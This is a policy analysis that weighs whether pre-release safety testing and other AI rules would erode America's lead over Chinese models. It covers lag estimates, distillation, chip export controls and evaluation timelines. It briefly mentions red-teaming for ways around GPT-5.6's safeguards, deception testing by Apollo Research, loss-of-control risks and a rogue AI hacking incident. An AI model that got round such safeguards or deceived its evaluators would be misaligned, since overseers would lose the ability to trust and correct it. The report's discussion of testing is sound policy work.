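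Kimi K3 is weak evidence for Sacks's conclusion. In July 2026 no American law required approval before release, and agencies had not yet finished even the voluntary framework. The closest thing to an approval requirement was the administration's export controls on Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models, which it lifted after the company added safeguards, according to Zimmermann (2026), in *New Chinese AI chatbot Kimi K3 rivals US leaders in the field*. Moonshot therefore came close to the frontier while American policy was roughly what Sacks recommends. This shows how thin the American lead may be, but doesn't show that regulation narrowed it.

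In September, House Speaker Mike Johnson, a Republican, opposed a government-imposed slowdown but not a voluntary one. AI companies "don't need the government to tell them to slow it down", he said in NPR's *Congress is under pressure to act on AI* (2026), and they should slow down if they want to. But he said a moratorium on developing AI would mean that "we will lose our edge to China". These positions can seem inconsistent, because a slowdown by every American developer would help China just as much if it were voluntary.

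Sacks made a similar distinction that month. In a post quoted in the Washington Free Beacon's *Hey Dario* (2026), he argued that developers already have commercial reasons to trade "some raw power for reliability and predictability". They could be liable for a damaging cyberattack, and customers dislike models that misbehave. A company that slows down for these reasons will presumably speed up again when slowing is no longer profitable, whereas a moratorium lasts until officials lift it. This argument against compulsion is coherent, but it relies on courts to make developers pay for the harm they cause, and a company can't fully pay damages that exceed its worth.

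Free-market institutes such as the Cato Institute rely on the internet precedent, and investors make the case too. *Replay 2025* (Horowitz, Andreessen and colleagues, 2026), a conversation with Sacks that the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz republished in July, covers permissionless innovation, regulation and the race with China. The firm also helped launch Leading the Future, a political fund that raised $125 million in 2025 to support candidates who favour AI-friendly policies and uniform federal rules, according to The Next Web. These investors stand to profit from faster releases, though their argument may still be right.

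Some of the measures that advocates of quick releases and the White House oppose would not delay a release. In February 2026 the White House told Utah legislators that it was "categorically opposed" to a bill by a Republican state representative, Doug Fiefia. The bill, which died in the state Senate, would have required frontier developers to publish safety and child-protection plans, and it would have protected whistleblowers. The case for speed has little bearing on such a bill, so an opponent would have to argue from the cost of compliance.

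### From sales to computing power

Releasing models brings in money. OpenAI's revenue rose from $3.7 billion in 2024 to $13.07 billion in 2025, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI made $13 billion in 2025 and lost $21 billion doing it* (2026). Anthropic's annualised revenue (roughly a recent month's sales multiplied by twelve) rose from $1 billion at the end of 2024 to $47 billion by late May 2026, according to InterCapital's *Meet the Father of Claude*.

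The link from revenue to computing power is less direct. OpenAI spent $34 billion in 2025, according to Stan (2026), in *OpenAI spent $34bn last year as it lines up for an IPO*. Its sales covered less than 40% of that, and outside money had to cover the rest. Anthropic has committed to buy about $800 billion of computing power, according to its share prospectus, as reported by Mowshowitz (2026) in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*. That is almost twelve years of sales at the company's third-quarter rate of $16.8 billion. Anthropic can meet those commitments only if it keeps growing very fast or investors keep believing that it will, so today's sales matter a great deal as a signal to investors. But the company also had $131 billion on hand, so one late model would hardly stop it from training the next.

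A developer that falls behind loses business. Mowshowitz considers Anthropic's 45% growth in the third quarter disappointing, and he blames it partly on a period when its models compared badly with rivals' in practical use. Those rivals included OpenAI, and money that moves from Anthropic to OpenAI stays in the United States. So releasing models quickly affects a company's revenue much more than the country's. If a federal rule delayed every American developer by a month, customers would gain nothing by switching between them. The country would lose only the business that went to Chinese models in the meantime and any that never took place.

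In Axios' *David Sacks' "Goldilocks" scenario* (2025), Sacks celebrates "5 major American companies vigorously competing on frontier models". A national lead that rests on competition among five companies can probably survive a pause by one of them.

It is also unclear how much lead the money buys. Constantin (2026) reports in *Trump's AI advisor says Kimi K3 shows* that after Kimi K3 appeared, the AI critic Gary Marcus questioned $1 trillion of American investment in AI by comparing it with what China spends. If a follower can nearly match the leader for much less money, an extra billion in revenue adds less to the lead than the argument's supporters assume.

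### What developers learn from users

Laboratory tests can't cover everything that millions of people will try. The Cato Institute makes this point in arguing for regulatory sandboxes, which let companies try products under relaxed rules. It argues that Americans will have to test and deploy AI tools to discover their risks and benefits. On this view, a long review before release can leave a model less safe, because its developer learns later about the faults that matter in practice.

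The mechanism is plausible, but none of its advocates estimates how much the use of one model improved the next. Developers may also get less data than the number of users suggests. According to InterCapital, about 85% of Anthropic's revenue comes from business customers, and businesses often refuse to let a developer train on their data. They still report faults, which is useful but gives the developer much less to learn from than training data would.

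A developer can also learn from a partial release. O'Brien reports that Anthropic gave Mythos to a small group of partners, such as technology companies and banks, and added another 150 organisations by 2 June. Partners like these are well placed to find security holes but would be much less likely to notice how a model treats a lonely teenager. A developer can therefore learn things from a general release that it would miss in a partial one, but a general release is a poor way to learn about irreversible harm.

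### A lead in capability and a lead in adoption

Advocates of speed often switch between two meanings of "lead", and a country can have either kind without the other. A lead in capability is the time a follower needs to match the leader's best model, while a lead in adoption is a larger share of the world's users, companies and governments relying on one country's products.

The Trump administration often defines a lead in AI by how widely American technology is adopted. Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser on AI, said in 2025 that "the metric is market share", covering chips, models and applications. He suggested counting the tokens, or fragments of text, that models process. Axios' *How the White House defines the AI race with China* (2025) points out that these would be hard to count, especially for Chinese products. David Sacks would consider the race won if American technology made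 up 80% of global computing power in five years, according to MeriTalk's *Sacks Lays Out How US Can Win AI Race, Warns of Repercussions*. If the Chinese company Huawei had 80% instead, "that means we lost", he said, according to CIO Dive. The administration planned to win such a share by exporting packages to allies, including "hardware, models, software, applications, and standards", MeriTalk reported when the Action Plan came out.

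The argument for adopting early is that switching later is hard. A government that has bought American chips, written software for them and trained its staff would have to repeat much of that work to switch to Huawei. This argument is convincing for chips but much less so for models, where the evidence about revenue counts against it. If Anthropic's customers can leave within a quarter for a rival's better model, being first did not lock them in.

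The best or earliest model doesn't always win users, either. A speaker in a discussion posted on Dailymotion claimed that Chinese models went from 1% to almost 30% of the world's token use in about 15 months because they were cheaper and good enough. Nobody can yet count all the world's tokens, so that number probably comes from a narrower sample and deserves little weight. But Kimi K3 fits the same pattern, since it cost roughly 40% less than its American rivals and Moonshot planned to publish its weights within days. Axios lists cost, a wish for more control and regulatory uncertainty as reasons why businesses were turning to open-weight models. Regulatory uncertainty supports Sacks's argument, but American companies can't match the lower cost and greater control just by releasing closed models sooner.

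The Action Plan describes the bottleneck as "limited and slow adoption", particularly in large organisations, more than a shortage of models. It attributes this to complex regulation, but also to distrust and a lack of clear standards for managing risk. If a hospital takes two years to adopt a model, getting the model a month earlier makes little difference. A credible safety test might help the hospital decide sooner.

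Protecting America's lead in market share sometimes requires the opposite policy from protecting its lead in model quality. Selling American chips to China raises America's share of the chip market, but Anthropic's Dario Amodei objects that the chips help improve Chinese models. Krishnan replies that the sales take revenue from Huawei and so slow its progress. The controls on Mythos and Fable involved a similar choice, putting security ahead of adoption abroad.

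### Defence and cybersecurity

The best evidence for releasing models quickly comes from cybersecurity. Soon after Anthropic announced Mythos, the treasury secretary and the chair of the Federal Reserve called an urgent meeting to warn the heads of Wall Street firms about it. A model like this can help defenders as much as attackers. In his June order, Trump told the government's cybersecurity agency to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get such tools, including frontier models where appropriate. While these institutions wait, someone else may find the flaws in their systems first.

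This is a serious objection to any review that simply withholds a finished model from everyone. But it supports giving defenders early access, as Anthropic's restricted release and Trump's order both do. General release gives attackers the model on the same day as defenders.

Such a scheme has drawbacks, because somebody has to choose who gets in. Juan Londoño of the Cato Institute told O'Brien that the National Security Agency's discretion over the process could let the government "weaponize" it against companies it dislikes. Businesses outside the chosen group also have to wait, and Hayes, Jolson and colleagues warn in *What the New AI Executive Order Means for Businesses That Use AI* that companies that rely on frontier models without building them face a new risk of delay.

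Military use depends on more than having the best model. When Anthropic announced Mythos, it was in a legal fight with the administration over a Pentagon contract. They disagreed about who decides how the armed forces may use the company's AI, according to the Washington Free Beacon. So a country can lead in commercial AI while its military and its leading developer are in court. The Action Plan recommends regularly comparing AI adoption by American security agencies with adoption by rival countries' agencies. This would make little sense if a commercial lead automatically became a military one.

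### What holding a model back costs

Advocates of quick release tend to leave out that it also helps rivals, who learn what is possible and can train their own models on the outputs. This may shorten the lead that release is meant to protect. Withholding a model prevents rivals from training on its outputs, but they still learn what is possible if the developer announces it, as they did when Anthropic described Mythos.

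Meanwhile, the developer can keep using the model internally. Mowshowitz reads Anthropic's prospectus as a plan for "closing the loop", another name for recursive self-improvement, and the company expects to lose to its rivals if it fails. If he is right, progress depends heavily on internal deployment, which a review at release does not restrict. Withholding a model also frees the chips that would have served customers, and the developer can use them for research.

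Advocates of speed can reply that a withheld model brings in no revenue to fund the next one. But a company can restrict one model and still increase its revenue, as Anthropic did in 2026. Its annualised revenue rose from $30 billion early in the second quarter to $47 billion in late May, while it restricted Mythos to selected partners and sold its other models. However, that was one company during an extraordinary boom, and it might have earned more if it had made Mythos generally available.

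In June, Sacks put the American lead at six to nine months, according to *Ex-White House 'AI czar' warns US could lose AI race to China* (Moriarty, 2026). If that is right, American developers have six to nine months to sell a new kind of capability before a Chinese model matches it. A 30-day review would take up 11% to 17% of that time, and a 90-day review would take up a third to a half. Developers would lose this time again with every new model.

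If every American model comes out three months late, the lead that customers see shrinks by three months once and then stays the same. It keeps shrinking only if the lost earnings, or the lost lessons from use, slow down training. This seems unlikely for a 30-day review, given how much of the money comes from investors and how much cash Anthropic holds, but it is a real possibility for a review of several months. Johnson's warning about a moratorium on development is stronger than the argument against either review, because a moratorium would directly stop work on the next model.

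## How large is the American lead over China, and what sustains it?

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) estimates that the best Chinese open-weight model was about three months behind the American frontier on 3 December 2026. Other estimates from 2026 mostly fall between two and eight months, and many are below the six to nine months that David Sacks gave in June. The estimates differ because they use different tests and because the lag changes with every major release. The lead rests mainly on chips and money, but also depends on how easily Chinese developers can learn from American models.

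### How to measure a lead in months

To measure a lag, an analyst picks a test, or an index that combines several, and notes the follower model's score and release date. The analyst then finds the first day on which a leading model scored at least as well. The lag is the time between the two dates.

Raschka used the Progress Index of the testing firm Artificial Analysis, which puts models from different years on one scale. Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose weights Moonshot published on 4 November 2026, scored 337. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached that level 64 days earlier, around 1 September. By 3 December no open-weight model had done better than Kimi K3.1 Pro, so the lag had grown to 93 days. Claude Fable 5.2 had meanwhile raised the frontier to 368.

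A lag measured this way grows by a day every day until the follower releases a better model, and then it drops. Estimates made just after a big Chinese release therefore understate China's usual lag.

American progress also comes in steps, so an American model rarely has exactly the same score as the Chinese model being compared. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, by scaling01, explains that an analyst can measure the lag from the American model with the next higher score, which understates it, or the next lower score, which overstates it. The alternative is to fit smooth trend lines to both countries' models and compare those.

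The estimated lead can change by months depending on which American model is compared with a Chinese one. Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 scored 151.6 on the index of Epoch AI, a research institute, when it came out on 20 April 2026. Google's Gemini 3 Pro had scored slightly more, 153.5, five months earlier, and OpenAI's GPT-5 had scored slightly less, 150.0, more than eight months earlier. The scores are also uncertain. Epoch AI's range for Kimi K2.6 is 148 to 159, which includes the score of GPT-5.5, released by OpenAI three days later.

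### Which tests, and which models

Z.ai, a Beijing company also known as Zhipu, released GLM-5.2 on 16 June 2026. *How far behind is open-source AI?*, by yaroslavvb, used Artificial Analysis's Intelligence Index and found the model level with GPT-5.4, which was 3.4 months old. *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), by the US government's testing office, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), found it level with GPT-5.2, which was six months old. GLM-5.2 was thus almost twice as far behind on CAISI's tests as on the Intelligence Index.

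CAISI uses a method borrowed from school examinations, with models as the students and tasks as the questions. It estimates an ability θ for each model and a difficulty δ for each task. The chance that a model solves a task is σ(θ − δ), where σ is an S-shaped function that turns any number into a probability. If ability equals difficulty, the chance is one half. Fitting this formula to all the results gives each model a single score, even if some models have not been run on every task.

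CAISI (2026) estimated that DeepSeek V4 Pro, a Chinese model, was about eight months behind the frontier. On the benchmarks DeepSeek chose to report, the model looked only about two months behind. CAISI committed to its tests, some of which were private, before it saw the results. On a private test of rewriting software in another programming language, DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 44% and GPT-5.5 scored 78%. On a public set of mathematics problems, DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 97% and GPT-5.5 scored 100%.

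Public benchmarks probably make followers look better than they are, because developers can tune their models to questions they have seen and old tests become too easy to separate good models from excellent ones. *How far behind are open models?* found that open models were eight to ten months behind on private benchmarks and four to six months behind on public ones. A gap in percentage points can mislead for the same reasons. Caixin Global (2026), citing Stanford's AI Index, reported that the top American and Chinese models were 2.7% apart, but that gap could still represent many months of work on the hardest tasks.

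Unreleased models make the lead hard to measure. Raschka notes that laboratories may have reached these scores earlier in private. In CAISI's tests, Anthropic's restricted Mythos Preview scored 57% on a benchmark of turning software flaws into working attacks. Opus 4.8, which anyone could buy, scored 38%, and GLM-5.2 scored 21%. An index that covers only public models misses the larger gap between Mythos Preview and GLM-5.2. Chinese companies presumably have unreleased models too, but outsiders know even less about those.

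The American lead is smaller when models are compared by what a fixed budget will buy rather than by ability alone. DeepSeek V4 Pro was cheaper to run than GPT-5.4 mini, the closest American model in price and ability, on five of seven benchmarks.

### The estimates for 2026

Several other groups have measured the lag of open-weight models, most of which come from China at the top of the rankings. Edwards and Emberson (2026), in *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months*, averaged it on Epoch AI's index. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) compared how long a task models can complete, using data from METR. Dborin (2026), in *Prediction*, took the average of 18 benchmarks. In Britain, the AI Security Institute looked only at hacking ability, in UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*

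| Source | Comparison | Lag in months |
|---|---|---|
| Raschka | Kimi K3.1 Pro, Progress Index, November to December 2026 | 2 at release, 3 a month later |
| yaroslavvb | GLM-5.2, Intelligence Index, June 2026 | 3.4 |
| Edwards and Emberson | Best open-weight models, January to May 2026 | 4 on average |
| Mozilla | Open-weight models, length of tasks | 4.4 |
| Dborin | Open-weight models, 18 benchmarks, June 2026 | Just under 5 |
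| UK AISI | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, hacking ability | 4 to 7 |
| CAISI | GLM-5.2, general ability, June 2026 | 6 |
| CAISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro, general ability, April 2026 | 8 |
| Epoch AI | Chinese models since 2023 | 7 on average, from 4 to 14 |

Epoch AI's two averages differ partly because one starts in 2023 and the other in 2026. Even the four-month figure may be low. It is based on an average gap of 8 points on the index, and Epoch AI finds that the frontier has risen by 14 points a year since late 2024. At that pace, an 8-point rise would take nearly seven months.

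It isn't clear that the gap is closing. Edwards and Emberson's estimate of four months was slightly longer than the three months Epoch AI had found in October 2025. In June, Dborin noted that a trend line through one popular index would bring the lag to zero on 3 December 2026. He doubted the prediction because the average over 18 benchmarks had hardly moved. On 3 December, Raschka measured a lag of 93 days.

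Kimi K3, which appeared in July, caused the greatest alarm. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) suggested that the assumed American lead of six to 12 months might have collapsed. Flanders-China's *Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S.* put the gap at a couple of weeks in its headline, and reported that Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute had written that China had caught up. Raschka's method gives a gap of 95 days.

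The gap in hacking was even larger at that point. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), a study by the British and American governments, tested models on 41 real flaws in the software that powers Chrome. The strongest models gained full control of the target in an average of 20 cases, while Kimi K3 never did. But Kimi K3 completed a simulated attack on a small corporate network in one of ten attempts.

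That gap narrowed. In September an American developer found that Zhipu's newest open-weight model could build complete attacks about as well as Mythos Preview, according to a joint report by the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House committee on the Chinese Communist Party. Anthropic had judged Mythos too dangerous for general release five months earlier. The committees concluded that nobody could still assume a safe six-month lead in cybersecurity. For some dangerous abilities, the lead is therefore about five months, even counting an American model that the public couldn't use.

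### Chips, money, talent and methods

Chips are the clearest American advantage. A large stock of them helps a company reach a given level of capability first, but a follower seems to need far fewer to reach it soon afterwards. Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, released in January 2026, nearly matched GPT-5's score less than six months after GPT-5 came out, with perhaps a tenth of the training compute. Epoch AI estimates that Kimi K2.5 took 5.8 × 10²⁴ operations to train and GPT-5 took 6.6 × 10²⁵, though it marks the GPT-5 figure as speculative.

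The financial gap is just as wide. Private American investment in AI was $285.9 billion, according to Stanford figures reported by Caixin Global. Z.ai's revenue in 2025 was $105 million, less than 1% of OpenAI's. But Chinese developers have other sources of money. After Z.ai listed in Hong Kong in January, its market value rose about tenfold, reaching $65 billion in July. The House committees report that state funds and subsidised computing also help Chinese developers bear heavy losses.

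American companies have less of an edge in talent and methods. China leads in research publications, with 41% of the top papers in Stanford's count. In its notes on *GLM-5.3*, Z.ai attributes every gain over GLM-5.2 to post-training, the stage in which a developer improves an existing model with examples and feedback. GLM-5.3 has the same base model as its predecessor but more than doubled its results on tests of its ability to build attacks. Better methods can evidently make up for some missing hardware.

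The speed of American releases sustains the lead in a more limited way. Each new model raises the level that Chinese developers have to match, and fast release brings in the revenue and lessons from users discussed in the previous section. Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) suggests that closed laboratories could pull ahead by training models directly on users' feedback. But each release also gives Chinese developers a better model to learn from.

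### Distillation

Distillation means training one model on the answers of another. A developer sends a stronger model many thousands of questions and tasks, records the answers, and trains its own model to produce similar ones. The stronger model's developer has already funded the trial and error behind those answers, so the follower spends less to get good examples. Companies often distill their own large models into smaller ones. The dispute is about developers who distill a rival's model in violation of the rival's terms of service.

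The House committees conclude that much of China's apparent progress comes from abilities extracted from American models, and that major Chinese developers used proxy networks and fraudulent accounts to get those models' outputs. In July Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, accused Moonshot of distilling Anthropic's Fable to build Kimi K3, according to ChinaTechNews.com's *Moonshot used banned Nvidia chips for Kimi K3* (2026). He described an internal platform that switched between ways of reaching American models to avoid detection. Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) reported that researchers at the software company Graphistry suspected something similar of GLM-5.2.

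These accusations don't show how much distillation contributed. Fable 5 came out in early June and Kimi K3 in mid-July, about five weeks later. That is enough time to improve a model in post-training but hardly enough to build a very large one from scratch, so Moonshot must have done much of the work on Kimi K3 before it could use Fable 5.

Distillation requires access to the leader's model, so it links the follower's pace to the leader's releases. Chinese developers can start learning from a better American model once it becomes available, but they have to discover more for themselves if its developer withholds it or blocks suspicious accounts. Z.ai missed its November target for its next flagship, GLM-5.5, partly because American safeguards against distillation had improved, according to an unnamed source in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI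 model development* (2026).

This weakens the race argument's premise that rivals will keep the same pace whatever the leader does. It matters less when only one company holds back, because a Chinese developer can use another American company's model instead.

### Export controls on chips

The United States bars sales of Nvidia's most advanced chips, its Blackwell line, to Chinese companies. For a long time, Chinese developers could still rent such chips in other countries. Kratsios alleged that Moonshot had bought servers with restricted chips and used others in Thailand, probably to train its models. Nvidia's chief executive disagreed, according to Stan's original article for The Next Web (2026).

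A Commerce Department rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 requires companies to get a licence before giving Chinese firms large amounts of computing power from advanced American chips in overseas data centres. Moonshot usually leaves about six months between major releases. People familiar with the matter told The Business Times that the company expects this gap to grow to 12 months or more if it loses all its overseas computing. The same restrictions could delay GLM-5.5 into 2027. *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) says Chinese models could lag by up to nine months.

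Moonshot's expectation is a worst case from unnamed sources, and companies may still obtain licences or evade the rule. But Moonshot has little reason to exaggerate its own weakness to customers. In early December, Congress was also considering stricter chip controls in its annual defense bill, and lawmakers were seeking Trump's approval, The Washington Sun reported.

Critics of export controls argue that the controls speed up China's own chip industry, and Sriram Krishnan makes a similar argument in defending chip sales. A developer that cannot buy or rent Nvidia chips has to turn to Huawei, which gains revenue and more programmers writing software for its chips. The controls may also have led Chinese developers to make do with less computing power. DW links the controls to the Chinese preference for open models built on "good enough" technology. Z.ai says a new design lets its 750-billion-parameter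 GLM-5.4 match models three or four times as large.

For now, Chinese chips do not seem to be an adequate substitute. Moonshot was looking for more Blackwell chips in July to build a much larger Kimi K4, according to *Moonshot AI reportedly eyes more Nvidia Blackwell chips for Kimi K4* (Chen, 2026). It also expects its release interval to double, which it probably wouldn't if Huawei could supply what it needs. The critics may still be right over five or ten years, in which case the controls are delaying China now but will leave the United States with a stronger competitor later.

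### How much delay could the lead absorb?

If every American developer stopped improving its models while Chinese developers kept their pace, the lead would shrink by a month for each month of the pause. A one-month pause would leave the United States ahead on every estimate in the table. A three-month pause would use up almost all of the 93-day lead that Raschka measured in December, but would leave a lead of three to five months on CAISI's older and harder tests. A six-month pause would eliminate the lead on most of the estimates.

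The United States could therefore lose about two or three months of development, as opposed to postponing releases, and still be ahead of China. It could perhaps lose more if unreleased American models are well ahead of the public ones. Someone who thinks the country needs a comfortable lead would accept a shorter delay.

The chip rule could increase this allowance. If the leading Chinese developer released a model every 12 months instead of every six, and each one started out as close to the frontier as before, the average lag would grow by three months, about enough to offset a 90-day halt in American development. But a slowdown that large would require a near-complete loss of overseas computing, and other Chinese developers would have to slow down as well.

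## How much would precautionary rules slow American developers?

Most of the rules under discussion would delay an American model by a few weeks if it passed its tests. Publication duties like those in state law hardly delay a release. Requiring outsiders to evaluate every new model would probably add one to three weeks, and a government decision afterwards would bring the total to three to five weeks. Most estimates put the American lead over China at two to eight months, and a later release need not slow work on the next model. A rule that made developers wait before using a new model themselves would slow them much more.

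### What developers pay for

A safety rule can cost a developer staff time, waiting time before release, projects that it abandons, and uncertainty about what the law requires.

The staff time needed to comply is a small expense for companies of this size. City Journal's *Why New York's New AI Legislation Is Problematic* (2025) had several language models read New York's RAISE bill and estimate the hours compliance would take. Their estimates ranged from 1,070 to 2,810 hours in the first year and from 280 to 1,600 in each later year. The highest estimate equals about one and a half full-time jobs. At $250 an hour, it comes to about $700,000, or 0.14% of the $500 million in revenue at which the heavier duties begin.

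These numbers are guesses by language models. Official estimates may not be much better, since Rinehart (2025) calls compliance estimates "notoriously unreliable" in *How Much Might AI Legislation Cost in the US*. The numbers are also for a version of the bill that required regular outside audits. New York later dropped that requirement, so the final law may cost less than estimated.

Safety testing takes far more resources than paperwork. OpenAI's automated search for ways around GPT-5.6's safeguards used the equivalent of more than 700,000 hours on an Nvidia A100 chip, or about three days on 10,000 of them. No law required this search, and a rule adds work only when it requires something the developer would not have done anyway.

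Developers would have to wait with every model the rule covers, and the length of the wait depends on how the rule is designed. Abandoned projects are the hardest part to estimate, because companies rarely announce what they decided not to build. Some would be dangerous models that the rule is meant to stop, but it would be a loss to abandon useful models because they might not earn enough to justify the tests.

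Uncertainty from differing state laws slows developers mostly once, and again whenever a state amends its law or another state passes one. So far the effect looks modest for frontier developers. In September 2025 Fu and Phillips-Robins found that the feared conflict between state laws had not materialised. California, New York and Illinois have all since passed frontier laws, but Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes a common template that has "effectively become a national standard". A developer can mostly follow the strictest version of each duty everywhere.

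Federal officials caused more uncertainty in 2026 than the states did. In June they barred non-citizens from Anthropic's two strongest models, and they asked OpenAI to stagger the release of GPT-5.6. According to The Next Web (2026), Brad Smith of Microsoft complained that the country now regulates AI without clear, transparent rules and leaves companies to negotiate case by case. A statute with published criteria could reduce this uncertainty, even if its formal duties were stricter.

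### Publication and incident reports

A developer can write its safety framework once and revise it occasionally. With each new model it also publishes a system card, a document on the model's abilities, tests and risks. Staff can write most of the card while the tests are running, so it should delay the release by a few days at most. The large developers published system cards before any state required them to. Incident reports take staff time after something goes wrong but don't delay a release.

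### Outside audits

Illinois requires large frontier developers to undergo a yearly compliance audit by an independent third party, according to KPMG (2026). This audit checks the company rather than the model. A yearly check on whether a company has kept its promises doesn't need to delay any particular release.

Evaluating each model takes longer. *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, by miclchen, lists how long outside testers have had access to models before launch. The list was compiled using an AI model and spot checks. Many developers don't disclose how long testers had, so the listed times may not be typical.

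| Model | Outside tester | Time |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 (February 2025) | METR | 7 days |
| GPT-5 (August 2025) | METR | 3 weeks |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max (November 2025) | METR | 2 weeks |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | UK AISI | 8 days |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | UK AISI | 3 working days |
| GPT-5.5 (April 2026) | SecureBio, on biological risks | 8 days |

Some of these testing periods were too short. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, gave no formal assessment of Claude Opus 4.6 because developing the necessary experiments would have taken significant time. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose models considers at least 20 business days, or four weeks, appropriate for most serious risks. Testers often get one to three weeks already, so adopting the European standard would add about one to three weeks. The added time would be shorter if testers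 worked on a nearly finished model while the developer ran its own tests.

Even with longer access to a model, an evaluator would not be independent if the developer controlled what it could publish. METR (2026) evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol under a confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve what METR published. Giving evaluators a legal right to publish their findings would not delay developers.

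### Testing with the power to block a release

In June 2026, Anthropic's Dario Amodei proposed in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that the government regulate frontier models somewhat as the Federal Aviation Administration regulates aircraft. A qualified third party would test each model above a computing-power threshold for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could make the other three worse. The government could block or reverse the release of a model with unacceptable risks. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Institute for Security and Technology, 2026) points out that the evaluator in OpenAI's proposal, published eight days before Anthropic's, could not block a release.

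The detailed version, Anthropic's *Advanced AI Framework* (2026), is less strict than the comparison with aircraft suggests. Developers would have to engage an independent evaluator "regularly" and publish a risk report at least every six months. The government could act if, for example, the evaluator had too little time or found a significant risk of catastrophe despite the safeguards. It might fine the company, block further model releases until the company fixed the problem, or in extreme cases restrict a model already in use. To prevent abuse, lawmakers could require the agency to seek these remedies in court. The framework doesn't clearly require an evaluator to finish its work before each release, so in its mildest form it might not routinely delay releases.

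The case of GPT-5.6 is the best American evidence of how long developers would wait if Congress required a passing result before release. OpenAI opened a limited preview on 26 June 2026, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, told staff that the government would approve access "customer by customer", The Information reported. About 20 partners got in, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wins US clearance for a broad GPT-5.6 rollout*. The Commerce Department's testing centre ran further tests while OpenAI kept technical experts in Washington to answer questions, Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported. OpenAI released the model generally on 9 July, 13 days after the preview began. Altman said that the company had made "many changes" after talking to the administration, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 and ChatGPT Work tool* (2026).

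The estimate of three to five weeks consists of one to three extra weeks for the evaluators and two weeks for the government's decision. One case is weak evidence, and the government may have given it unusual attention. OpenAI might also have launched before 26 June if nobody had asked it to wait.

| Design | Added wait per release | Share of a 93-day lead |
|---|---|---|
| Publication and incident reports | None to a few days | A few percent at most |
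| Yearly audit of the company | None | None |
| Outside evaluation of each model | 1 to 3 weeks | 8% to 23% |
| Testing with power to block, if the model passes | 3 to 5 weeks | 23% to 38% |

The last column uses the shortest recent estimate of the American lead that accounts for the time since the last Chinese release. A five-week delay would be about 14% of the eight-month lead that CAISI measured in April. The delay does not accumulate from one model to the next.

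If a model fails, its developer must repair it before release, and nobody can say in advance how long that will take. In November 2026, Anthropic postponed a frontier model by six weeks to strengthen safeguards against unauthorised hacking. Amodei said the company could wait longer if it was not satisfied by January, according to CyberScoop's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026).

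Queues for testing could also lengthen the wait. Five companies have testing agreements with the Commerce Department's centre. If each released a covered model every 11 weeks, the interval between GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6, evaluators would have about 24 models to test a year. At four weeks per model, two teams could just keep up in one area of risk, so the four areas in Amodei's proposal would need about eight teams. That is a small number of teams, but their members would need rare skills. Anthropic concedes that a mature system of independent evaluation does not yet exist. *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (Federation of American Scientists, 2026) suggests using federally funded research centres, which already have secure facilities and defence contracts, and judges the extra time and expense manageable.

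All of these estimates concern delays to release. Suppose a developer's own researchers also had to wait four weeks before using each new model. If their work stopped completely during the wait, an 11-week cycle would stretch to 15 weeks, and American developers would lose about 14 weeks of progress a year, enough to use up the whole 93-day lead. In practice, researchers would keep working with the older model, so the loss would be smaller. But a regulator who worries most about automated research has good reason to want tests before internal use, and requiring them would create a much sharper conflict between safety and keeping the lead.

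### Evidence from California, Europe and China

California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026 and has not visibly slowed anyone. OpenAI released GPT-5.5 in April and GPT-5.6 in July, and the federal government caused the delay between them. This is decent evidence that developers can publish frameworks and reports without losing much time, but we can infer little from it about stricter laws. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) objects that the state has no systematic way to verify compliance, and a rule that nobody checks is naturally less likely to slow developers.

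The cost may also rise as California fills in the details. According to *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), the state still has to decide how detailed safety frameworks should be and how it will sort incident reports. A low cost doesn't mean the law works well, either. *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reported that the law did not cover an OpenAI hacking incident in 2026, and State Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote the law, thinks its narrow scope was a mistake.

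The European Union's AI Act has applied to developers of general-purpose models since August 2025, though the European Commission could not fine them until a year later. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the accompanying code of practice. They therefore already do some of the work an American law would require, so a compatible federal rule would cost them less than a wholly new one.

In November 2025 the Commission proposed to postpone the Act's duties for "high-risk" uses, such as hiring and credit scoring, by up to 16 months, partly because the technical standards were not ready. Critics often cite the Act's delays as proof that it was unworkable, and the postponement is a fair warning about writing duties before anyone knows how to meet them. But those duties concern uses of AI, so the postponement does not measure how long frontier testing takes.

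Europeans have also had to wait for some American products. Google opened its Bard chatbot to Americans in March 2023 and to EU users only in July, after the Irish data protection regulator raised concerns. The AI Act was not yet law, so privacy rules explain that delay. Europe's weakness in frontier AI isn't good evidence against the Act either, since Europe was behind before the Act passed and has less capital and computing power.

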